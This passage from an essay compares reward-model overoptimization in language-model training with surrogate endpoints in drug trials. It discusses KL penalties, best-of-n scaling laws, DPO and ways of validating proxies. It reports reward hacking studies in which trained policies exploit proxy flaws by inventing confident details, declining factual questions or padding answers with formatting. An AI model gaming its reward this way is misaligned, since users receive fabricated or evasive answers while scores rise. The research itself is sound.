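Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same $a$ for every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak is very sensitive to $b$. Lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 in this example moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

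The formula can't be right near $d=0$, because its slope, $a-b-b\log d$, grows without limit as $d$ shrinks. The researchers tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which fixes the slope at the origin but predicted high-KL results much worse. They also tried a power of $d$, which needs a third constant. The best fits had a power close to zero, where the curve is almost the same as the logarithmic one. The formula therefore describes policies that have already moved some distance from the starting policy.

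The logarithm also makes it hard to estimate regressional Goodhart from the difference between the proxy's slope and $a$, as Gao and colleagues do. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats changes $\log d$ by a constant, which becomes part of $a$. If the proxy's slope in the example were 1.2, this difference would be 17% of the slope in nats and 9% in bits. The predicted peak is the same in either unit, so the problem affects only how the fit is interpreted. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem.

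### Why KL cannot rank the two methods

In these experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a higher KL. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the result of the last one, so the changes build on each other.

Reinforcement learning policies can move many more nats than best-of-n before gold reward falls, probably because much of that movement has little to do with reward. So KL probably doesn't measure optimization pressure in the same way for both methods. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward removed most of the difference between them. Reinforcement learning still needed more proxy reward than best-of-n at first to achieve the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

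More recent experiments show how large the mismatch can be. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter policy with no explicit KL penalty. Under PPO, gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of 27 nats from the initial policy. Best-of-n would need about 1.8 trillion candidates to reach the same divergence.

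Gold reward can peak at different KL distances even for two reinforcement-learning algorithms. In the same experiment, gold reward under GRPO, a variant that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, peaked at 1.27 at a KL of 39 nats. Under PPO it peaked at 1.20 at a lower KL, so stopping GRPO there would have been too early.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL, policies trained with different penalties had about the same gold reward. The penalty determined how far training moved along the curve but didn't raise the curve, so it affected gold reward much as stopping early would. If this holds generally, a developer could train without the penalty and stop at the right moment without losing any gold reward.

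The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which makes sense because the objective favors a policy that gets more proxy reward for the same KL. However, the gold reward did not measurably increase, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the training settings that developers choose, and say they had seen some evidence of this. PPO also complicates the comparison because it limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version. This slows the drift from the starting policy even without an explicit penalty, so runs without the penalty had one restraint and runs with it had two. Gao and colleagues don't know why the built-in restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one.

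### Human judges

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* had already studied a similar question with human judges instead of a gold model. The researchers used PPO with a range of KL penalties to train policies to summarize Reddit posts, then asked people to compare the policies' summaries with ones written by the posts' authors. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

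Here the judges were people, and their preferences also reversed, so the falling gold curves can't all be artifacts of using one model to judge another. The benefit before the reversal was also large. With moderate optimization, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples. Length explains part of such gains. For a 6.7-billion-parameter policy, controlling for length lowered the preference rate by about 5 points, to roughly 65%.

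The study doesn't test whether the penalty acts like early stopping. That would require comparing policies at the same KL but with different penalties. The study also covers only short summaries, which readers can judge fairly easily.

### Training without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in methods that don't train a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the preference data.

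Rafailov et al. (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As KL grew, the models' win rate typically rose and then fell. Many loosely constrained policies performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

These methods never use a separate reward model to score new text, so a reversal can happen without the policy exploiting flaws in one. Flaws in the preference data, or in what the policy learns from them, can be enough to cause it. Penalizing length changed the curves but did not remove the falls.

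The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. These data therefore support a rise and fall but don't distinguish between the two formulas. The same plots also combine results from different coefficients and different stages of training. A single curve described them reasonably well, which is compatible with the idea that distance matters more than the route taken.

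Model size mattered more here than it had for Gao and colleagues, who found that larger policies peaked at almost the same KL as smaller ones. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to overoptimization. The results don't necessarily conflict, because under DPO, changing the size of the policy also changes the size of the implicit reward model.

### Environments with a known true reward

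Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used simulated environments small enough to calculate the true reward exactly, so they didn't need a judge. In one, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. They created proxies by mixing the true reward with a second, randomly chosen one, then optimized each proxy at many levels of pressure. One way they reduced the pressure was to reward randomness in the agent's choices, which works like a KL penalty for departing from a policy that picks every action equally often.

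True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how the environments and proxies were generated, so it is not an estimate for language models. It does show that a reversal is common but not inevitable, even when the proxy is wrong.

They explain this geometrically, representing each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward has one direction in which it rises fastest. Inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward as long as the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

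This suggests a stopping rule. After each turn, the proxy improves less per unit of movement. A developer who knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward can calculate the rate of improvement below which some possible true reward could be falling. Stopping at that rate prevented a fall in every experiment, but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Reward is lost because the rule stops when any true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. A KL penalty strict enough to rule out any reversal may similarly give up reward.

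### Newer gold models

Gao and colleagues had found that the gold reward fell, but Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* that it levelled off. They trained two small policies, a Qwen model and a Llama model, against proxies from the same two families, with a KL coefficient of 0.005. The gold reward was the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters each. They put both rewards on a common scale to calculate the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward did not match.

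This unmatched share ended at 41% to 66%. They also asked the policies factual questions, and questions about invented things such as nonexistent studies and towns:

| Policy | Proxy | Unmatched share of gain | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details made up about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
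| Llama | Before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither proxy checked facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained against it invented more such details. Policies trained against the Llama proxy learned to avoid answering factual questions, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. One policy's share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. The average gold reward did not show this drop, partly because the prompts used to measure it rarely included factual questions, so a plateau in the average can hide a severe loss on one kind of task.

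The researchers credit the KL penalty with preventing a fall in gold reward, but their evidence is thin. After its peak, gold reward fell by at most 0.007 standard deviations with stricter coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05, and by 0.067 with a looser one of 0.001. But they ran each stricter setting only once and describe the looser run as exploratory. In the main experiment, which used a coefficient of 0.005, the falls ranged from 0 to 0.10, so the looser run was not clearly worse. Training also stopped after 600 steps, and a longer run might have shown a reversal.

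Their results also show that best-of-n and reinforcement learning can produce similar curves of gold against proxy reward through different flaws in the proxy. They removed headings, lists and other formatting from the Qwen policy's answers and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the proxy reward that gold reward did not match at the end of training against the Qwen proxy. They found no such effect with best-of-n.

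Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did find that gold reward eventually fell despite the penalty. They trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to write summaries, with a KL coefficient of 0.01, and measured gold reward with an 8-billion-parameter model. Gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 nats, then fell while proxy reward kept rising. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses dropped towards 50%, no better than guessing. With a coefficient of 0.001, gold reward collapsed.

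These results show that a KL penalty doesn't guarantee a plateau. The experiment with the reversal used a coefficient twice as large, but its penalty wasn't necessarily stricter, because the two experiments used different rewards, tasks and training lengths.

### A limit on damage or a repair

Supporters of the KL penalty see it as a way to limit the harm an imperfect proxy can do. Aouad and colleagues describe a preset KL budget as the "consensus recipe" from research on overoptimization. Ono and colleagues conclude that a nonzero penalty "remains useful" even alongside their own method for reducing the proxy's errors, because that method also failed when the KL coefficient was 0.001.

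Critics object that the penalty does not correct the proxy. Wang, Liu and Blanchet accept that such constraints can be useful, but argue that they also suppress valuable improvements and hide the question of what the policy should be optimizing. Rafailov and colleagues say that the penalty alone has not been enough to prevent reward hacking. A cap on a drug's dose has the same limitation, since it reduces patients' exposure to side effects without making the drug safer.

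The two views are compatible if the penalty only determines where training ends up on the curve of gold reward against KL. A better training signal could raise the curve. Ono and colleagues tried to do this by giving less weight to responses for which a small change in the reward model would reverse the direction of the update. With the smallest policy, the gold model scored the resulting summaries above human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% for standard training with the same penalty. The final gold reward was also higher than the peak under standard training, so stopping standard training at its peak would not have matched it.

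That is the strongest evidence here that a developer can do better than just stopping training at the right time, but the advantage was not consistent. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the same task, the new method won 66% of comparisons and standard training won 67%. The researchers also used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, which a developer without a reliable judge could not do.

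Wang, Liu and Blanchet changed the reward differently. Their method considers a range of plausible rewards around the proxy and tries to limit how far the policy falls short of the best policy under any of them. In practice, it gives a bonus to high-scoring responses that the policy still rarely produces. Peak gold reward was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 0.79 for a method that simply assumed the worst plausible reward. Correcting for proxy errors can therefore do more harm than good if the method also discards useful information.

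Another option is to collect new preference data during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the final gold reward rises by $b\,d\log k$. In the earlier example, four stages would raise the gain at the original peak from 1.36 to 3.24. They did not test this prediction, and it can't hold for very many stages, because each stage's distance would then be close to zero, where the formula fails.

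Wang, Du and colleagues tested a correction that needs a trustworthy judge for only a fraction of the responses. During training, they occasionally replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward and penalized the policy for large gaps between the two. Raising the share of responses checked from 2% to 20%, while keeping the expected penalty for these gaps constant, increased the policy's win rate with independent AI judges by about 4 points. Rare checks with severe penalties barely helped.

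### Large-scale training

Public evidence on the KL penalty comes mostly from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. It doesn't show whether developers of the largest commercial models still use the penalty, or how strong they make it.

Wang, Du and colleagues examined successive versions of Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that give a partial view of practice at a slightly larger scale. The models' developers used DPO to train on preferences, so the coefficient $\beta$ still tied the policy to a reference model. They then trained on tasks with checkable answers, which need no reward model. Formatting became more common by 15 to 24 percentage points during the DPO stage and stayed level during training on the checkable tasks.

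## Whether the turning point can be predicted in advance

In the best-of-n and reinforcement-learning experiments, researchers found turning points by going past them and watching gold reward fall. Drug companies can't deliberately push patients past a turning point, and a developer without a trusted judge wouldn't notice the fall. Both fields therefore test a proxy before they rely on it. Medicine has a series of increasingly demanding tests, while machine learning mostly checks the reward model's accuracy on comparisons held out of training.

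### Correlation in individual patients

The simplest test of a surrogate in medicine is whether patients with better surrogate results also do better on the true outcome. A strong correlation helps doctors predict which patients will live longer, but it doesn't show that changing the surrogate will help them. In CAST, patients whose extra heartbeats were easy to suppress were less likely to die, yet the drugs that suppressed those beats increased mortality.

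A surrogate can also correlate with survival partly because it counts deaths itself. *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy* compares two surrogates in prostate cancer. The first, the time until a blood marker shows that the cancer has returned, had a rank correlation with survival of between 0.23 and 0.41 in three groups of trials. The second also counts a patient's death as an event, and its correlation was between 0.59 and 0.69. Much of that improvement may come from counting the deaths that the surrogate is supposed to predict.

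### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard, that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). The surrogate must predict the outcome, and a treatment effect on the surrogate must lead to an effect on the outcome. The most demanding criterion is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment they received should not change our estimate of their risk.

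Suppose 10% of patients with a low level of some marker die, and 20% of those with a high level. On placebo, 20% of patients have a low level, so 18% die overall. A drug increases the share with a low level to 70%. If the risk at each level is the same on drug and placebo, 13% of patients on the drug die, and the drug meets the criterion. Now suppose the drug also damages the heart, adding 3 percentage points to the risk at both levels. Deaths on the drug are then 16%, a reduction of two percentage points instead of the five predicted from the marker. The drug no longer meets the criterion because patients with the same marker level die more often on the drug than on placebo.

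Showing that a surrogate meets this criterion is hard. A trial may find no difference in outcome between treated and placebo patients with the same marker level because it is too small to detect one. Those patients may also differ in other ways, since a patient who needed the drug to reach a low level may be sicker than one who reached it on placebo. In 2002, Frangakis and Rubin proposed comparing what would happen to the same patients with and without treatment. Under their criterion, if the treatment wouldn't change a patient's surrogate, it shouldn't change that patient's outcome either. But researchers can observe each patient only with treatment or only without it, so they need further assumptions to estimate the other result.

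Neither approach shows where the turning point is. A drug can meet the criterion at a low dose, where its side effects are too small to matter, and fail it at a higher dose.

### Correlation across trials

Researchers can keep the benefit of randomization by comparing whole trials instead of patients. For each trial, they plot the treatment's effect on the true outcome against its effect on the surrogate. They then calculate R², the share of the variation in effects on the true outcome that the surrogate effects account for. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level*, a scheme for grading the evidence on colorectal cancer surrogates, gives up to eight points for this trial-level association and at most two for the association in individual patients.

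One trial can't settle whether a surrogate is valid. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer-screening trials in which the surrogate, diagnosis at an advanced stage, was valid. The trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on the surrogate but only a 37% chance of detecting one on cancer deaths. Many would therefore have found an effect on the surrogate but not on deaths, making a valid surrogate look invalid.

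Germany's IQWiG, an institute that evaluates treatments, considers a surrogate proven only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the correlation R is at least 0.85. It considers one invalid if the upper end is 0.7 or less. Kemp and Prasad call these cut-offs arbitrary but useful. Their example of a good surrogate is disease-free survival after colon cancer surgery, which had an R² of 0.9 across 15 trials.

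Few cancer surrogates do so well. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* examined 73 drug uses, approved between 2005 and 2020, that had no documented survival benefit. For 35 of them, the reviewers found no published study of how well the surrogate predicted survival. Among the other 38, the correlation was high (at least 0.85) for 10, or 26%, medium for 7, and low (0.7 or less) for 21, or 55%. Kemp and Prasad cite an earlier review of 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival, in which 23% were high and 52% low. The two reviews may have drawn on some of the same studies, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. The Chinese figures also leave out drugs known to prolong survival, whose surrogates may have predicted survival better.

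In immunotherapy, the share of patients whose tumours shrink is a weak guide to survival. *The Relationship Between Response Rate and Survival Benefits in Randomized Immunotherapy Studies* found that this share explained 50% of the variation in effects on the time until the cancer grew or the patient died, but only 16% of the variation in effects on survival.

Most of these correlations use surrogate and survival results that are already known. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* came closer to testing a forecast. PFS2 measures how long patients live before their cancer grows on the next treatment after the one in the trial. Across 15 breast cancer trials, PFS2 explained 51% of the variation in survival effects. When the researchers used the first reported PFS2 results to predict survival after long follow-up, PFS2 explained 31%. Only nine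 trials had the data for this test, so the true figure could be far higher or close to zero.

Decision-makers often have no such evidence. Kemp and Prasad report that the FDA approved 55 cancer drug uses on the basis of a surrogate between 2009 and 2014, and that 36 of them had no trial-level validation study. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* found 37 surrogates in 18 appraisals by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to pay for. The appraisals gave a measure of association with the final outcome for only six of the surrogates.

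### The surrogate threshold effect

R² measures how closely the trials fit a line, but a doctor with a new trial result needs to know whether patients will benefit. For that, the doctor can use the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts a real improvement in the true outcome, after allowing for uncertainty.

Suppose a set of cancer trials follows the line

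$$\text{extra months of survival}=0.5\times\text{extra months before the cancer grows}-1,$$

and 95% of new trials fall within 1.5 months of it.

| Delay in cancer growth (months) | Predicted survival gain (months) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0 to 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 |

The threshold is 5 months, because only above that point does the whole range lie above zero. If the trials were closer to the line, with a range of only half a month on either side, the threshold would fall to 3 months. (In practice the range widens away from the average trial.)

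A regulator can also choose how much risk of harm to accept. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives a formula for the smallest surrogate effect that keeps the probability of a harmful true effect below a chosen level. If errors are normal, a 5-month delay in this example leaves a 2.5% chance that the drug shortens survival. A regulator willing to accept a 10% chance could set the threshold at about 4 months.

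Thresholds can depend heavily on which trials researchers include. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* studied treatments aimed at a small number of secondary tumours. Across 18 trials, the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.79 for cancer growth or death. It was 0.80 in the six trials that admitted patients with up to three secondary tumours, and 0.58, a much larger treatment effect, in the nine that allowed up to five. Subgroups this small give imprecise estimates, but a doctor who used the overall figure could be too optimistic about some patients.

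Kemp and Prasad object that researchers may try many thresholds until one appears to work by chance. This is a serious problem when researchers search for a threshold, but less so when they calculate a single one from a line they chose in advance.

The more basic difficulty is that the threshold is a minimum, whereas predicting a turning point requires estimating a maximum. A rising straight line has no maximum, since it implies that more improvement in the surrogate is always better. Researchers would have to fit a curve instead, using trials that pushed the surrogate far enough for the curve to bend.

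### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Developers usually test a reward model on preference comparisons held out from training, measuring how often it gives a higher score to the response the annotator preferred. Random guessing gets 50%, and inconsistent labels keep even a perfect model below 100%. For example, Aouad and colleagues used noise that changed about a third of the gold model's labels, so the gold model itself would have agreed with only about 66% of the noisy labels.

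This test can identify a useless reward model, but it is less reliable for choosing between usable ones. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally resistant to optimization. The more accurate judges that Raychev and colleagues trained mostly led to a lower peak gold rating, though they also differed from the others in how they learned.

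Optimization can also make a proxy's measured accuracy out of date. In Ono and colleagues' study, the proxy ended up little better than guessing on the policy's own responses. A developer could detect this by collecting new comparisons during training, but that would not predict the turning point in advance.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how large the differences between scores are. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained with stretched scores that kept every response in the same order, so accuracy was unchanged, but gold reward collapsed.

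### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Average accuracy gives every comparison equal weight, while an optimized policy mostly depends on how the proxy ranks the best responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out what this difference implies. They assumed that the proxy gives the right overall spread of scores but assigns some of them to the wrong responses. If $q(u)$ is the true rank of the response at proxy rank $u$, with both ranks between 0 and 1, the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has an expected win rate against the starting policy of

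$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the response with the highest proxy score has about 150 times the weight of the median one, so the proxy's errors on the highest-scoring responses matter far more than its errors elsewhere. The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so proxies with different errors can be compared at the same distance from the reference policy.

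When the proxy misranked the best responses, the calculated win rate looked acceptable at low KL divergence and then collapsed. When it ranked the top 10% correctly and misranked the rest, the win rate quickly approached the best possible at moderate KL. When it ranked a larger top share correctly, such as 40%, even the lowest possible win rates were close to the optimum.

Best-of-n gives the same pattern. Suppose proxy A ranks the bottom half of responses correctly but reverses the order of the top half. It misorders a pair only when both responses are in the top half, so its accuracy is 75%. Proxy B ranks the top 10% correctly but reverses the order of the other 90%, so its accuracy is only 19%, far worse than guessing. These are the resulting win rates against a random response from the starting policy:

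| Responses drawn (n) | Perfect proxy | Proxy A (75% accurate) | Proxy B (19% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 66% | 45% |
| 16 | 94% | 56% | 79% |
| 64 | 98% | 52% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% | 99.9% |

A developer who tested both proxies at n = 4 would keep A and reject B. But at n = 64, A has lost almost all its benefit, while B is nearly perfect. Real reward models are unlikely to be as strange as B, but the example shows that neither high accuracy nor a successful test at low pressure guarantees a good result at high pressure.

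However, the finding that the top 10% nearly suffices depends on a strong assumption. In this model, responses of equal true quality always get equal scores, and a proxy that ranks the top 10% correctly never places a bad response among them. A rare artifact with a huge undeserved score would break that assumption and could do much more damage than confusion among good responses. If a proxy reverses only the top 10%, even unlimited selection returns a response better than 90% of the others.

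The researchers also tested a way to improve rankings among the best responses. For each prompt, they used a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and rewarded the policy for the criteria that a language model judged its response to have met. A second model refined each rubric by comparing two responses and adding criteria that separated them. If accuracy among the best responses matters most, comparing two excellent responses should help more than comparing two good ones.

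Win rates against a stronger model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, followed this pattern:

| Rubric | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

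GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics. Zhang and colleagues chose it to avoid a mismatch between the preferences behind the reward and those of the judge, but the win rates could therefore include mistakes that the rubrics and the judge share. Scores also rose, but by less, on separate health and finance tests based on experts' criteria. The experiment supports paying more attention to the best responses, but it doesn't measure how accurately any rubric ranked the top 10%.

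### Forecasting human gain from repeated ratings

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* tries to forecast the whole start of the curve before any optimization. The method needs a sample of items, such as summaries, each with a proxy score and at least two human ratings. It predicts the gain in average human rating as

$$\text{gain}\approx A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}+B\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

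The formula comes from making high-scoring items gradually more probable. If $s$ is the strength of this push, measured in standard deviations of the proxy, the gain in human rating is at first $\rho\sigma s$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and human ratings and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the human ratings. The KL divergence is at first $s^2/2$. Substituting $s=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ gives the initial slope, $A=\sqrt2\,\rho\sigma$, which is proportional to the correlation. $B$ measures how the curve starts to bend and depends on whether people rate items with extreme proxy scores above or below average, with a correction if the proxy scores are skewed.

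The researchers tested the method on collections of summaries, machine translations and stories that several people had rated. They usually treated one person's ratings as the proxy and the other people's as the true outcome. In a further test, GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores for the summaries. They estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items, predicted the gain on the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. At a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, the average errors as a share of the average gain were:

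| Items and proxy | Error using A alone | Error using A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human rater | 14% | 8% |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 24% | 17% |
| Translations, human rater | 15% | 10% |
| Stories, human rater | 5% | 4% |

These forecasts are good, but a KL divergence of 0.10 nats corresponds to discarding only the worst tenth of responses. Even best-of-2 sampling normally exceeds that.

The formula has the same shape as the one that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, with $A=a$ and $B=-b$. Calculating the turning point from $A$ and $B$ near the start would require very precise measurements. In the earlier example, with $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the predicted gain at 0.10 nats is 0.291. With $b=0.2$ the gain is 0.296 and the turning point is at about 1,400 candidates. With $b=0.3$ the gain is 0.286, and the turning point is at about 43. Both gains are within 2% of the middle value, and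 the method's errors were at least twice as large as the difference it would need to detect. The researchers also warn that a negative $B$ means only that the gain is starting to level off, not that it will eventually fall.

Estimates of $B$ are also sensitive to artifacts. When the researchers gave 1% of the stories proxy scores eight standard deviations too high, the new estimates of $B$ had almost no relation to the originals. In ordinary cases, adding a second expert rating for each summary reduced the average error in $B$ from 0.062 to 0.043.

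Most of these tests reweighted existing items without training a model. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO and used a second reward model in place of human ratings. At an average KL divergence of about 0.04 nats, the actual gain was 0.021, half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved. The forecast missed the actual gain by 0.017 on average, an error only slightly smaller than that from predicting no gain. Part of the problem was that training did not follow the path the formula assumes.

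### When a test at low pressure is enough

A test at low pressure supports a claim about high pressure only if the relation between proxy and true outcome stays the same between the two levels. In the earlier artifact example, best-of-10 gave an average true value of 0.77 whether one candidate in 10,000 was an artifact or one in a million, but the turning point was near 900 candidates in the first case and 50,000 in the second. No analysis of the best-of-10 results could reliably distinguish the two cases, because the winner among 10 candidates is almost never an artifact.

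The surrogate threshold effect has the same limitation. If the cancer trials in the numerical example had delayed tumor growth by at most 6 months, predicting the survival gain from an 8-month delay would require extending the line beyond the data. A drug that delays growth by 8 months may have to be more toxic. More trials with delays of 2 or 3 months would make the line more precise, but they wouldn't show whether an 8-month delay requires a more toxic drug.

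People often extrapolate successfully. Additional LDL reduction from intensive statin treatment prevented about as many vascular events as earlier trials had predicted, and the best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues chose from results up to n = 1,000 also worked at n = 60,000. If researchers understand why the proxy tracks the outcome, or have seen it do so in many varied trials, they have some basis for predicting what will happen when they push the proxy further.

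A known mechanism justifies extrapolation only if it covers what the treatment does besides changing the proxy. Knowing how LDL damages arteries doesn't show whether a particular drug will damage muscle. The mechanism also has to apply to the patients in question. Gosho, Nagashima and Sato (2012), in *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research*, note that a surrogate makes sense only for a specified clinical endpoint, class of treatment and population. Researchers sometimes have to rely on data from a different disease. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes a heart-failure trial designed around a threshold of 40 extra metres walked in six minutes. The figure came partly from trials in pulmonary arterial hypertension because no such data existed for heart failure.

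A prediction based on many trials needs those trials to vary the factor that will change. Fifty trials of one standard dose are weak evidence about twice that dose, and trials of one drug class may not apply to another. *Bivariate network meta‐analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* allows the relation between surrogate and outcome to differ between treatments. Its predictions of a new treatment's benefit still assume that a treatment with no average effect on the surrogate has none on the outcome. A drug with a serious side effect outside the surrogate's pathway violates that assumption.

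In machine learning, the most promising way to predict a turning point is to extrapolate from similar proxies that researchers have already pushed past theirs. Gao and colleagues found trends regular enough to predict peak gold reward for proxies of different sizes, and Aouad and colleagues found that the peak also rises predictably with the number of comparisons. A developer could use such trends to estimate when a new proxy will fail if its training data, policy and optimization method resemble the earlier ones. The estimate would be much less trustworthy for a reward model trained in a new way, because its highest scores may reflect a kind of mistake that the earlier proxies never made.

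## What each field measures and what it misses

Drug trials usually measure the true outcome, but they test very few levels of pressure on the proxy. Reward-model experiments test many levels, but they usually measure a substitute for the true outcome.

| | Drug trials | Reward-model experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Truth standard | Deaths, strokes, fractures or symptoms in the treated patients | Usually a larger reward model's score, sometimes human ratings or checkable answers |
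| Levels of pressure tested | Usually two, occasionally three or more | Dozens or hundreds |
| Repeatability | Poor: a repeat takes years, and after a harmful result it would be unethical | Good in principle, though researchers often report only one or a few runs |
| Delay before the truth emerges | Months to years | Seconds for a gold model; researchers rarely follow the effects on users |
| Harms outside the proxy | Visible if they are common and appear before the trial ends | Invisible unless the judge or a separate test looks for them |
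| Differences between individuals | Each patient gets one treatment, so individual effects stay hidden | Each prompt can go through every level, but one judge stands in for all readers |

A count of deaths is hard to dispute, but it may be incomplete, because investigators stop a trial when the treatment looks harmful. The investigators in CAST, ACCORD and MOXCON had little choice about stopping early, so nobody learned how the harm would have developed. The trials may also overstate the size of the harm, because investigators check deaths at intervals and stop when the gap between groups is wide, which is more likely when chance has widened it.

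The famous medical failures also lack a denominator, the total number of surrogates tested. CAST and torcetrapib are well known because the harm was large and unexpected, while a surrogate that works as planned attracts little attention. If outcome trials had exposed 20 harmful surrogates, that would be 40% of 50 tested but only 4% of 500. The reviews of cancer surrogates come closest to a full count, but they often found low correlations, which are not the same as harm. Karwowski and colleagues could report how often true reward fell in their simulations because they ran all of them, though in artificial environments.

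In most reward-model experiments, the judge is another model, which may share the proxy's errors. Suppose both models add 0.5 points for longer answers, and a policy lengthens its answers in a way that makes them 0.3 points worse for readers. The judge's score, called the gold reward, then rises by 0.2 when it should fall by 0.3.

Human judges would catch that error but might make others, because people sometimes choose an option that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

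Neither field measures individual differences well. More people died on intensive treatment in ACCORD, but no one can tell which deaths the treatment caused. Researchers who study reward models can follow a single prompt through every level of optimization pressure, as Gao and colleagues did with the riddle about the sponge. But if an answer delights 60% of readers and offends the rest, one judge's score can't show the split.

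### Are medical failures evidence about reward models?

CAST and torcetrapib look like warnings to anyone who optimizes a reward model. The argument for treating them as evidence has three premises:

1. **Same structure.** Both fields optimize a measurable stand-in that leaves out part of what matters.
2. **Same mechanism.** The proxy and the true outcome part for the same reasons in both fields.
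3. **Similar pressure.** Developers push their proxies at least as hard as doctors and drug companies push theirs.

If all three hold, we should expect reward models to fail in much the same way as surrogate endpoints, and perhaps as often.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a mathematical reason to think drug trials and reward models share a structure. In its model, several features of the world matter, the proxy counts only some of them, and all of them draw on the same limited resources. Maximizing the proxy drives every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level, because anything spent on those features could have raised the proxy instead. The proof applies whether the features describe a patient's health or an AI model's answers.

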